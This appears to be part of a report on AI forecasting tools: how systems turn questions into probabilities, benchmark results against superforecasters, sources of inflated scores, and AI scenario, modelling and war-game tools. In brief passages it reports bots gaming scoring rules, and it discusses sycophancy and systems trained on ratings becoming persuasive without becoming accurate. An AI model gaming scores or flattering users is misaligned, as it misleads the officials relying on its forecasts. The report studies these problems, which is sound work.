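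A procurement contract or a habit of consulting forecasts can continue after a change of model. The track record carries over less well, because the new model may make different mistakes from the one officials came to trust. Developers could test the new model on fresh questions before they switch, but this takes time.

Governments can also be slow customers. Finnveden guessed that developers should improve their tools elsewhere first, though he held this view weakly and would have welcomed correction from someone who knew governments better. Forethought saw more value in getting imperfect versions into use, partly to show developers what users need. On the worry about trust lock-in, it replied that some tool will come first anyway, and that it might be worse if the people who worry about lock-in stayed out. Their involvement only helps if users can tell which tools were built carefully,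 so Forethought also wanted outsiders to be able to audit how the tools work.

### Comparing cost and durability

Forethought gave arguments for these levers but no measurements of how much time they gain, so the comparison below is a rough judgement.

| Lever | Cost to a funder | What survives a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Data and strict-cutoff models | Low for small models, very high for strong ones | Dated text and questions, but not the models |
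| Benchmarks | Moderate, with regular upkeep | Most of the value, while scores still separate good systems from poor ones |
| Scaffolding and post-training | Moderate, mostly salaries | Little beyond links to private data and training examples |
| Computing power | Low to persuade, out of reach to buy at scale | The commitment, if the company keeps it |
| Barriers outside AI | Low for an interface, higher for procurement | Contracts and habits, but only part of the track record |

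A funder who expects a crucial decision in six months might reasonably choose scaffolding, even though it won't last. If the decision is several years away, data and benchmarks look better. Forethought noted that even when data is the main shortage, a prize for better benchmarks might achieve more than collecting the data directly.

### What Coefficient Giving looked for

Coefficient Giving wanted AI to make forecasts more accurate or more relevant. By accuracy it meant a good result under a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which doesn't measure whether anyone needed the forecasts. The Brier score is a penalty for poor calibration, minus a reward for telling likely events from unlikely ones, plus a term for how unpredictable the events are overall. The forecaster described earlier, who correctly gives half the questions a 50% chance and the other half 10%, therefore scores 0 − 0.04 +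 0.21 = 0.17.

A forecast is relevant if it helps someone make a decision with large consequences. Coefficient Giving pointed out that when a candidate's chance of winning an election moves from 45% to 60%, most people have no clear reason to change their plans. Forecasts of emissions under a particular carbon tax or of hurricanes in a particular region are more useful.

For forecasting, the call named these kinds of project among others:

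- Automated forecasters answer questions like those on public forecasting platforms. Accuracy is usually the main test.
- Model builders help turn an explanation in words into a quantitative model, such as a diagram of causes or a program that calculates with probabilities. Other people can then see which assumptions matter.
- Question generators write large sets of questions that will resolve soon, for training and testing. Coefficient Giving wanted research into whether these really make forecasters more accurate.
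- Question decomposition tools turn a vague question into measurable parts, as in the treaty example.
- Written rationales explain the reasoning behind a forecast. Coefficient Giving thought that a good record alone often fails to convince decision-makers, and that a tool could fit the explanation to each reader.

Model builders, decomposition tools and written rationales depend heavily on scaffolding, so a stronger general model may soon do much of the same work without it. Question generators should stay useful longer because they produce data. New accuracy benchmarks had to improve on existing ones such as ForecastBench.

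The call's section on sound reasoning covered tests of whether models are truthful, know their own limits and give consistent answers. For example, if one official asks how likely a treaty is to hold and another asks how likely it is to fail, the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Coefficient Giving also wanted better measurements of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. It thought the market would work against progress on sycophancy because customers like mild flattery. It was less sure of its ideas on sound reasoning and expected to fund more forecasting projects.

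It also invited benchmarks of relevance, including tests of tools that generate questions. These are harder to build than tests of accuracy because events eventually show whether a treaty failed, but no comparable record shows which questions the official should have asked before signing it.

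## How AI forecasting systems work and how accurate they are

Most AI forecasting systems use scaffolding to guide a publicly available language model through a series of steps that turn a question into a single probability. By late 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

### From a question to a probability

The basic design of AI forecasting systems is a few years old. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched for relevant information, generated forecasts and combined them. The test questions were published after the models' training data ended. On average, the system was nearly as accurate as the combined forecast of people on competitive forecasting platforms, and in some settings it was more accurate.

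Cassi AI's system, which led the ForecastBench leaderboard in July 2026, follows the same outline with more steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes its main stages. For a treaty question from earlier, "Will a signatory refuse an inspection by 31 December?", a system of this kind would work roughly as follows:

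1. It splits the question into smaller ones, such as which signatories have already objected to inspections.
2. It writes search queries for each of them.
3. It retrieves recent documents. In a live forecast the newest are usually the most useful, but in a test on past events the system must see only text from before the forecast date.
4. It filters out documents that are irrelevant or out of date.
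5. A language model reasons from what is left and gives a probability.
6. The system repeats the fifth step several times, with the same model or different ones.
7. It combines the probabilities into one forecast.
8. It may then correct the result for past errors in calibration.

The reasoning step can be simple. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs its own bots with a prompt of about 30 lines. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Each bot forecasts five times and submits a combination of the five.

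Two common ways to combine forecasts are the median and the mean of the log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For *n* forecasts, the mean is *m* = (1/*n*) Σ ln(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)), and the combined probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)). Suppose that five runs on the inspection question give these invented answers:

| Run | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
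| 2 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The median is 30%. The mean of the log-odds is −0.93, which converts back to 28%. If the fifth run instead misread an old article as news of a refusal and answered 99%, the median would still be 30%, but the log-odds method would give 48%. The median is therefore safer when single runs make gross mistakes. Averaging log-odds makes better use of small probabilities, because it treats the difference between 1% and 2% as large, while the median may ignore it. In Cassi's system, another language model reads the reasoning behind the separate forecasts and produces the final one, so it may notice if one run got its facts wrong.

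Developers often calibrate a system's forecasts with a further adjustment to the log-odds. In Platt scaling, they find the two numbers *a* and *b* that would have made the system's past forecasts most accurate, then replace each new log-odds value *x* with *ax* + *b*. If past forecasts were too close to 50%, *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 1.3 and *b* = 0, a 30% forecast becomes 25%. If past forecasts were too far from 50%, *a* might be 0.7, and 30% becomes 36%. This kind of correction improved the Brier score of bots' yes-or-no forecasts from two Metaculus tournaments by 0.016 on average. Some developers also stop their bots from giving probabilities very close to 0 or 1, because one confident mistake can cancel months of small improvements in the score.

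A user sees little of this process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (separate model runs that each take part of the task) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7% and explained that several unlikely things would all have to happen, including new treatments against very many viruses and wide public use of them. The answer is easy to follow, but nobody can score it before 2040.

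### What newer systems changed

Many early systems searched once and gave the results to the model. Newer ones let the model read the results and decide what to look for next. They can also use sources that few human forecasters would have time to read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. GreeneiBot2 won Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament. Its maker says it runs several research services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question.

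Developers now also mix models from different companies, because averaging forecasts removes more error when their errors are less correlated. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in the spring tournament, included xAI's Grok for this reason. If *n* forecasts have errors of equal size and every pair has a correlation of *r*, averaging them leaves a fraction (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the error variance. In a hypothetical example, averaging five runs of one model with a correlation of 0.9 would leave 92% of the variance, while averaging five different models with a correlation of 0.5 would leave 60%. Adding weak forecasters eventually makes the combined forecast less accurate. In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a team of all 274 bots did far worse than a team of the best ten.

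More computing time per question helps too. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. All eight pairs answered the same questions, so the results aren't independent.

Reinforcement learning on resolved questions is one form of the post-training described earlier. The model forecasts the same question many times, and training makes the reasoning behind the better-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose three attempts gave a treaty a 40%, 60% and 80% chance of failing, and it failed. Their Brier penalties are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, so training most strongly reinforces the reasoning behind the 80% forecast. Because an attempt can score well by luck, the model learns sound habits only over many questions.

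The results so far are promising, though they mostly come from tests on past questions. The start-up Lightning Rod trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Foresight-32B, that scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions, where lower is better, against 0.211 for a 235-billion-parameter model that received only a prompt. Mantic, a British forecasting company, trained an open model in a similar way and raised its score on a different Metaculus scale, where higher is better, from 38.6 to 45.8, level with Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's best models at the time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mantic also gives its system paywalled datasets, and Preseen is trying to score news pundits' records to decide which pundits to use.

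By a rough estimate, scaffolding is worth about 6 to 12 months of progress in the models. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the top five bots with elaborate scaffolding beat a simple bot on the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) put general models about six months behind the specialized systems.

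Scaffolding used to help less. Metaculus's best simple bot placed second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, the first time none of its simple bots reached the top ten. Metaculus attributes the change to models that can make better use of the software around them.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One market question asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The two halves count equally in the overall score.

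The human forecasts are much older than most of the AI forecasts, because the 39 superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), each superforecaster or member of the public answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, and the benchmark combined their answers. *ForecastBench* (2024) found that the best models of the time were less accurate than the superforecasters. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 still trailed the superforecasters by 0.02 in Brier score, at 0.101 to their 0.081. A straight-line projection then put parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

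In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It compared each leading system with the superforecasters and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy for Cassi (*p* = 0.41) or for systems from xAI (0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (0.14). A high *p*-value doesn't prove equal accuracy, because a test with few questions would often miss a real difference. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

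Cassi was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Market questions are harder for AI than dataset questions because they often require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions depend more on looking up figures and past rates, which language models do quickly. In a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

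The AI systems and the humans answered different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market's price from each forecaster's score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, found that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market scored 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, which is slightly better, since lower is better. Those 57 questions determine half of the superforecasters' overall score.

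The published scores use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. On market questions in August 2026, Cassi had 76.6 and the superforecasters had 75.6. The superforecasters made no new forecasts between April and August, but their index fell from 80.3 because the benchmark adds back the average difficulty of the whole question pool, which had become harder. Readers therefore can't compare scores from different months to tell whether a forecaster has improved.

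Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but some of its criticisms are sound. The superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas in practice they discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. Combining individual forecasts recovers part of that advantage, but it can't replace discussion or account for later news. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would provide newer human forecasts but wouldn't answer Good Judgment's other complaint unless the forecasters can also confer and update.

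### The Metaculus tournaments and Cup

For each comparison, Metaculus recruits human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, based on their records on the platform and the clarity of their explanations. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 comparison, in which 173 bots competed on 297 questions and ten Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' answers. Metaculus chose a ten-bot team to compare with the Pros, using results from the questions the Pros didn't answer. If it had chosen the team using the shared questions, part of the team's score on them would have been due to luck.

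For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability). If the bots forecast 60% and the Pros forecast 70%, the bots' score is −15.4. A score of zero means equal performance.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
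| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In summer 2026 the gap was smaller still. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the bot team, which is not significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.935). If the Pros typically gave 70% to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%. The spring interval includes a true average of about 67%, so a modest human lead remains possible.

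Individually, the best Pros still do better than the best bots. Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. The team scores are closer partly because many of the bots' wins in spring were by larger margins, although the Pros did better on 64% of the questions. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, but each group of questions is too small for firm conclusions.

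In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass the Pros by mid-2027. Progress was faster than this simple projection suggested, at least for teams with elaborate bots. Metaculus based the projection on models with a standard prompt, while the tournament teams had much better scaffolding.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal competition, open to both people and bots. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, Hindustan Times reported, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reported that AI models took the top two places. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

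A win in the Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and with hundreds of competitors the winner is usually lucky as well as skilled. The Cup also rewards entrants for being more accurate than others for longer, which favours a program that can check every question at any hour. Constant updating would help an official too, but it isn't the same as better judgement. Before the season ended, Telling the Future compared such results to exhibition matches.

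If one person can win a competition with a few thousand dollars, as Liang did, forecasting tools for ordinary questions may need very little philanthropic money. Grants can add more on the kinds of questions these competitions leave out.

Some companies cite their trading profits as evidence of accuracy instead. FutureSearch bet $100,000 where its system disagreed with the prediction market Kalshi and had gained 6% since June, and one of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Sustained profits would be good evidence because they require beating other people's forecasts. But successful traders are more likely to publish their results than unsuccessful ones, and returns depend on how much a trader stakes on each bet.

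### What inflates the scores

Papers claimed that AI systems matched human forecasters before live results were available, and some of those claims were premature. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that many forms of leakage make the results hard to trust, and that good test results may not carry over to real forecasting. Leakage means that information from after the forecast date reaches the system, for example through the training data or updated web pages discussed earlier. A search engine may also rank old pages by how important they later became, so even correctly dated search results can hint at the outcome.

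A small amount of leakage could explain the lead over superforecasters that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports. On two past rounds of ForecastBench, its system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters scored 0.111, where lower is better. The developers found leaks in 1.65% of the system's search results. A leak that reveals the answer cuts the penalty on that question from about 0.11 to nearly zero, so leaks on 3% of the questions would be enough to produce a lead of 0.003. Each question draws on many search results, so leaks in 1.65% of results could affect more than 3% of questions. The developers also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

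Adjusting a bot's forecasts but not the crowd's can have a similar effect. In 2024 the developers of a bot called 539 reported that it scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). They had applied Platt scaling, a method of recalibrating probabilities, only to the bot's forecasts. Without it the bot scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

Live questions prevent leakage, but entrants can still copy market prices. ForecastBench shows some entrants the market price of each market question, and others can look it up. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price every time would score 70.9 on the Brier Index. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5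 without it, barely above the score for always answering 50%. Those models have no web search or other scaffolding, so the 51.5 understates what a full system could do without the price.

Copying market prices doesn't fully explain Cassi's result. Its index of 76.6 is well above 70.9, and also above the 72.3 it would have scored by copying the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to demonstrably beating the market, and neither result holds up after correcting for testing 527 entries at once. Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so the comparison between them and Cassi is reasonably even.

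AI systems showed less independent judgement in other live tests. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), leading models predicted every match of the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off. They chose the bookmaker's favourite in 86% to 90% of matches and did not beat the betting market. Good Judgment reports that the Financial Times compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The system matched the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market-based trackers.

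A forecast that matches the market is worthless to a trader, but it could still give an official a convenient summary of what informed people believe. However, many of the questions an official asks, such as how a particular government would respond to a particular inspection clause, are unlikely to have an active market. A system that depends on market prices would be much less accurate on those questions, and an official couldn't tell this from its ForecastBench score. *Forecast-Dojo* avoids the problem by testing systems on 230 past events and withholding both the outcomes and the market probabilities. Someone choosing a tool for a government should give more weight to tests of this kind, provided that the tests also control leakage.

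Easy questions are a third source of inflated accuracy scores. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model with a forecaster who knows only how often similar questions resolve yes. If 5% of them do, answering 5% every time earns a Brier score of 0.0475. A system that scores 0.05 on such questions looks excellent but does no better than this baseline. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the market price already gave a nearly certain answer. The adjustment for difficulty removes most of this advantage from the rankings, but raw Brier scores, such as those quoted in press releases, still include it.

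Developers also exploit details of the scoring. On some numerical questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, bots gained points by putting all their probability on whole numbers. People can't easily do this because they have to draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage. Its software also rejects the most absurd numerical forecasts from both bots and people, so the scores leave out some of the worst mistakes an unchecked bot would make.

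### Long-range and conditional questions

Most of the questions behind these scores resolve within months and concern kinds of events that have happened many times before. The scores therefore don't show whether a system can forecast several years ahead or predict events without close precedents, such as the collapse of the first treaty on AI training.

Some of the benchmarks' limitations should ease as more questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-range questions and dataset questions. The choice of topics is also a limitation. *AIA Forecaster* criticizes the live benchmarks for including questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, which are weak evidence of performance in any particular field.

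Human forecasters also become less accurate the further ahead they predict, so a fair test would compare people and AI systems over the same time span. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

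An official deciding whether to sign a treaty needs conditional forecasts, and the evidence on AI's accuracy at these is less favourable. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand them. The experts Astral Codex Ten spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts. The institute was preparing a benchmark for them, with results expected in "a few months", which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

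## Tools for scenarios, modelling and strategic advice

An official who knows the probability that a treaty will fail still doesn't know how it might fail or which clause would make failure less likely. Governments use scenario exercises, quantitative models and expert advice to answer those questions. AI tools for this work are mostly prototypes. Developers have tested some of them for cost and consistency, but it is much harder to test whether a scenario or a piece of advice was right.

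### Forethought's three designs

Forethought's design sketches cover three tools for what it calls strategic awareness. The first is the forecasting system from the opening treaty example, which turns an ordinary question into precise ones and gives a probability for each. It could also warn the user when its record on similar questions is weak. Forethought believed developers could already build a basic version. A very good version would need more accurate forecasts, better explanations and a way to detect questions unlike those it has learned from.

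The second tool plans scenarios on request. The user describes a situation and a proposed action, such as signing the treaty while a large country stays outside it. The system would then work as follows:

1. It fills in the details of the situation. The user can settle the important ones or leave them open as things to vary.
2. It identifies the main actors and forces, and researches them if necessary.
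3. It moves forward in time. Language models choose each actor's moves, as players do in a role-playing game, and a "game master" model judges what happens as a result.
4. It repeats the simulation hundreds of times.
5. It looks for patterns across the runs, such as events that often come before a collapse.

The user gets a summary of how often each outcome occurred and what it depended on, and can ask what would happen under different conditions. Forethought's main concern was validation, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then. Any bias in the game master would also affect everything that follows from its rulings. Forethought suggested starting with war games that already have rules, and using models with a strict knowledge cutoff to test which scenario methods would have been informative in the past.

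The third tool automates the analysis of public information, known as open-source intelligence. Suppose a signatory's minister announces that an inspection must wait because of building work. An official clicks on the statement, and the system compares it with a database of facts and earlier inferences about that government and returns about a page of possible motives, with evidence for each. Forethought pointed out that the most important information is often private, and that governments would reveal information more selectively if they knew others were using such tools. It is also hard to tell which of several plausible motives is the real one. Forethought therefore proposed starting with cases where the truth usually comes out, such as companies' behaviour around earnings announcements, and turning each suspected motive into predictions that people can check.

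### Breaking a vague question into parts

All three tools need some way to turn a vague question into precise ones. Nobody can score a forecast on "Will an AI treaty hold?" until someone decides what holding means. An official might replace it with three questions about the treaty's first two years:

1. Will any signatory give formal notice of withdrawal by 31 December 2028?
2. Will the treaty's inspectors report by that date that a signatory refused them entry?
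3. Will the inspectors, or at least two member governments, publicly report by that date that a signatory trained a model above the cap?

Suppose the forecasts are 10%, 25% and 22%, and the official counts the treaty as holding if all three answers are no. Multiplying the chances of "no" gives 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.78, or about 53%. This is correct only if the three events are independent. They probably aren't, since a government that plans to exceed the cap has a reason to keep inspectors out. Depending on how the failures overlap, the treaty's chance of holding could be anywhere from 43%, if they never occur together, to 75%, if they overlap as much as possible.

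Conditional forecasts remove this ambiguity. If there is a 90% chance of no withdrawal, an 80% chance of no refusal given no withdrawal, and a 90% chance of no reported breach given neither, the probability that the treaty holds is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 65%. But AI systems have so far been worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones.

The three questions also miss the case where a signatory trains a model in secret and nobody finds out, since all three answers would be no. Forethought suggested building a tool to look for such gaps, and collecting examples of vague questions paired with the precise ones that help answer them.

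Good forecasters do use decomposition. In *Forecasting Best Practices*, an interview published by the American policy research organisation RAND, Joseph Matveyenko describes his forecasting as an exercise in decomposition. He had the top accuracy score in RAND's forecasting programme from May to September. He starts from historical rates, then builds statistical models to check his assumptions. Cassi's system also splits up questions, but neither his score nor the system's ForecastBench score shows how much of their accuracy comes from this step. A clearer test would run the same system with and without it.

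### Joining scenarios to crowd forecasts

One reader of Forethought's summary suggested merging the forecasting and scenario tools, so that likelihoods from the forecasting tools feed into the scenario tools. RAND and Metaculus have designed a method called integrated strategic forecasting that does this with people. Scenario planning helps officials imagine very different futures but doesn't estimate which are more likely. Crowd forecasts give probabilities, but only for narrow questions.

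The method has five stages. The project team first agrees on the topic, the timescale and who will use the results. It then writes scenarios and breaks each into drivers of change and observable signals, which it turns into forecasting questions. Next, it arranges the questions on a map that shows which driver each one concerns. As the forecasts change, the team feeds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios, and reconsiders its assumptions if a question resolves surprisingly. Finally, it briefs policymakers and starts again, ideally in time with their planning cycle. Metaculus has used AI to generate the map for a question about how desktop AI agents would change the field.

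The team chooses questions by their value of information, which is how much better a decision would be if the answer were known. Suppose a government values a signed treaty at +10 if it holds and −10 if it fails, and values not signing at 0. If the treaty has a 60% chance of holding, signing is worth 2 on average. A rival's parliament has a 70% chance of ratifying the treaty. Ratification would raise the treaty's chance of holding to 80%, and rejection would lower it to about 13%. If the government could wait for the answer, it would sign only after ratification, which is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 on average. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 4.2 − 2 = 2.2. A question that could only move the chance of holding to 55% or 65% is worth nothing for this decision, because the government would sign in either case.

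There is little evidence yet on whether the method improves decisions. Its developers call it exploratory. A similar framework on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Quantified collective intelligence integrating forecasting*, had been tried only a few times when its designers invited comments. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* also recommends using forecasts alongside scenario planning rather than in place of it.

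RAND has closed the forecasting initiative that developed the method. Its archive holds 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people, and 298 of its 409 questions have scores. Researchers can use this data to study how accurate the crowd was. To learn whether the combined method is useful, they would also need records of what officials did with the updated scenarios.

### Models written from a prompt

Squiggle AI writes quantitative models for people who can't program or don't have time to. It uses Squiggle, a programming language for estimates that are ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a user can enter the cost of treaty inspections as probably between $30 million and $90 million, and the program carries that uncertainty through to the final result. Gooen (2025) explained in *Introducing Squiggle AI* that even subject experts often make programming mistakes in such models.

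Squiggle AI uses a language model to write a program from the user's description of what to estimate. The language model repairs the program until it runs, then revises the estimates and documents the assumptions if the user wants. At its release in January 2025, Squiggle AI used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each program usually took between 20 seconds and three minutes to produce and cost 10 to 35 cents. In one example, it compared giving $1 billion to the Against Malaria Foundation with spending it on restoring Notre Dame cathedral. It estimated that the donation would add about 8 million years of healthy life and the restoration about 9,000.

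Gooen reported that building a model took him 10 to 30 minutes with the tool, down from two or three hours. About 20 people attended workshops on the tool, and they strongly preferred it to writing the code themselves. In the months before the announcement, 30 people outside the team used it 168 times. This is encouraging evidence that the tool is convenient, but most of it comes from the tool's maker.

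Nobody had measured the models' accuracy, partly because the true cost-effectiveness of anything is hard to establish. Gooen warned that the models were often badly overconfident and left out important considerations, and that repeated runs could produce very different results. Agreement between runs doesn't prove accuracy either. When a reader asked about the European rule that bottle caps must stay attached to bottles, two runs with added background research put the cost at about €5.1 billion and the benefit at 30 to 3,000 years of healthy life. Gooen thought the benefit estimate was wildly overconfident if it was supposed to include sea life.

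An official can learn from a model even if its numbers are wrong, because its assumptions are written out and easy to change. If changing them shows that the case for inspections depends almost entirely on how often inspections catch a violation, the official knows to investigate that rate next. With advice in ordinary prose, officials often can't tell which assumption matters most.

### War games and their referees

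Language models already play war games similar to Forethought's scenario tool. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes several experiments. In one, WarAgent, language models simulated the First and Second World Wars. In another, Rivera and colleagues had models act for nations in invented crises and scored how far they escalated. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that fairly small models could finish a game of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances, for about $1, so 300 runs would cost about $300. A detailed simulation of a treaty would probably cost more.

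Language models don't reliably behave like the people they represent. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared them with human experts in a war game between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion between players or just state a team's moves. The simulations also couldn't reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences. The study advised against using language models for such decisions in the real world. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Allen and McDonald in which language models beat people in simplified strategic simulations with clear payoffs. Newer models may imitate people better, but greater skill at strategy wouldn't prove it, because a model could play better than a foreign minister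 and still predict that minister's decisions poorly.

The game master, or adjudicator, causes a separate problem. *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint by Epstein (2026), examines it using nine games from the Long Game Project, to which Epstein belongs. For each action, a player stated the odds of success, an adjudicator turned them into a target number, and a twenty-sided die roll decided the result. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls fixed and changed only the adjudicator.

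When an AI judge set the target freely, rerunning it changed 14% to 16% of the outcomes. When the judge adjusted a target set by the rules, rerunning it changed only 3% to 6%. Each game had 42 actions, so a rerun changed about six outcomes per game in the first case and one to three in the second. The overall success rate can hide such changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the 378 results that the rules alone would have given, but the number of successes rose by only eight.

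The players in these games followed a script, so they couldn't react to the new rulings. In a live simulation, one different ruling could change every later move. Developers of scenario tools should therefore give the game master explicit starting points where they can. Forethought suggested that good forecasts could provide these starting points, such as the probability that a government refuses an inspection.

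Repeating a simulation reduces the effect of inconsistent rulings but doesn't correct bias. If a treaty collapses in 40% of 300 runs, the 95% interval is about 34% to 46%. That interval measures uncertainty about how often treaties collapse in the simulator, not in reality. If the game master consistently underestimates how much governments fear inspections, 3,000 runs will give a narrower interval around the wrong number. Epstein likewise measured how stable the rulings were, not whether they were correct.

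### Scenarios from explicit rules

Scenario tools can use rules instead of a language model. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a planning program. Analysts write down which events are possible, what each event requires and what it changes. The program searches for every outcome it can reach within a fixed number of events, and produces one story for each. Because the rules are explicit, a critic can see why the program included or excluded a particular war.

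Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the method on relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as they stood on 1 January 2021. With up to five events per story, it produced eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. Three of those pairs had exchanged attacks by 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine had not, nor had Russia and the United States.

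If someone picked five of the 15 pairs at random, the chance of including all three real wars would be about 1 in 45. But random choice is too easy a standard, because an informed person in 2021 would hardly have given a war between Israel and the United States the same chance as one between Israel and Iran. Abdelwahed and colleagues also wrote the rules after the wars happened, and said that the exercise was not a standalone test. One of the stories correctly ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, but along the way Ukraine asks Iran for help against Russia, so an official who used the story to prepare would have watched for the wrong signs.

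In a second trial, on shipping routes, the program generated scenarios that included both the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea. It missed the resulting stoppages at European factories because they required a longer chain of events than the program allowed. The program also can't generate events that the analysts left out of its rules, so it is least useful for events that nobody thought of.

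### The ground-truth problem

Apart from forecasting systems, most of these tools lack ground truth. A scenario can be useful even if it never happens, and the results of advice also depend on luck and on how well people carry it out.

Developers still need some signal to improve a system, and the obvious substitute is people's ratings of how helpful its answers are. Training on these ratings can make the system more persuasive without making it more accurate, because people may prefer advice that sounds confident and agrees with them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

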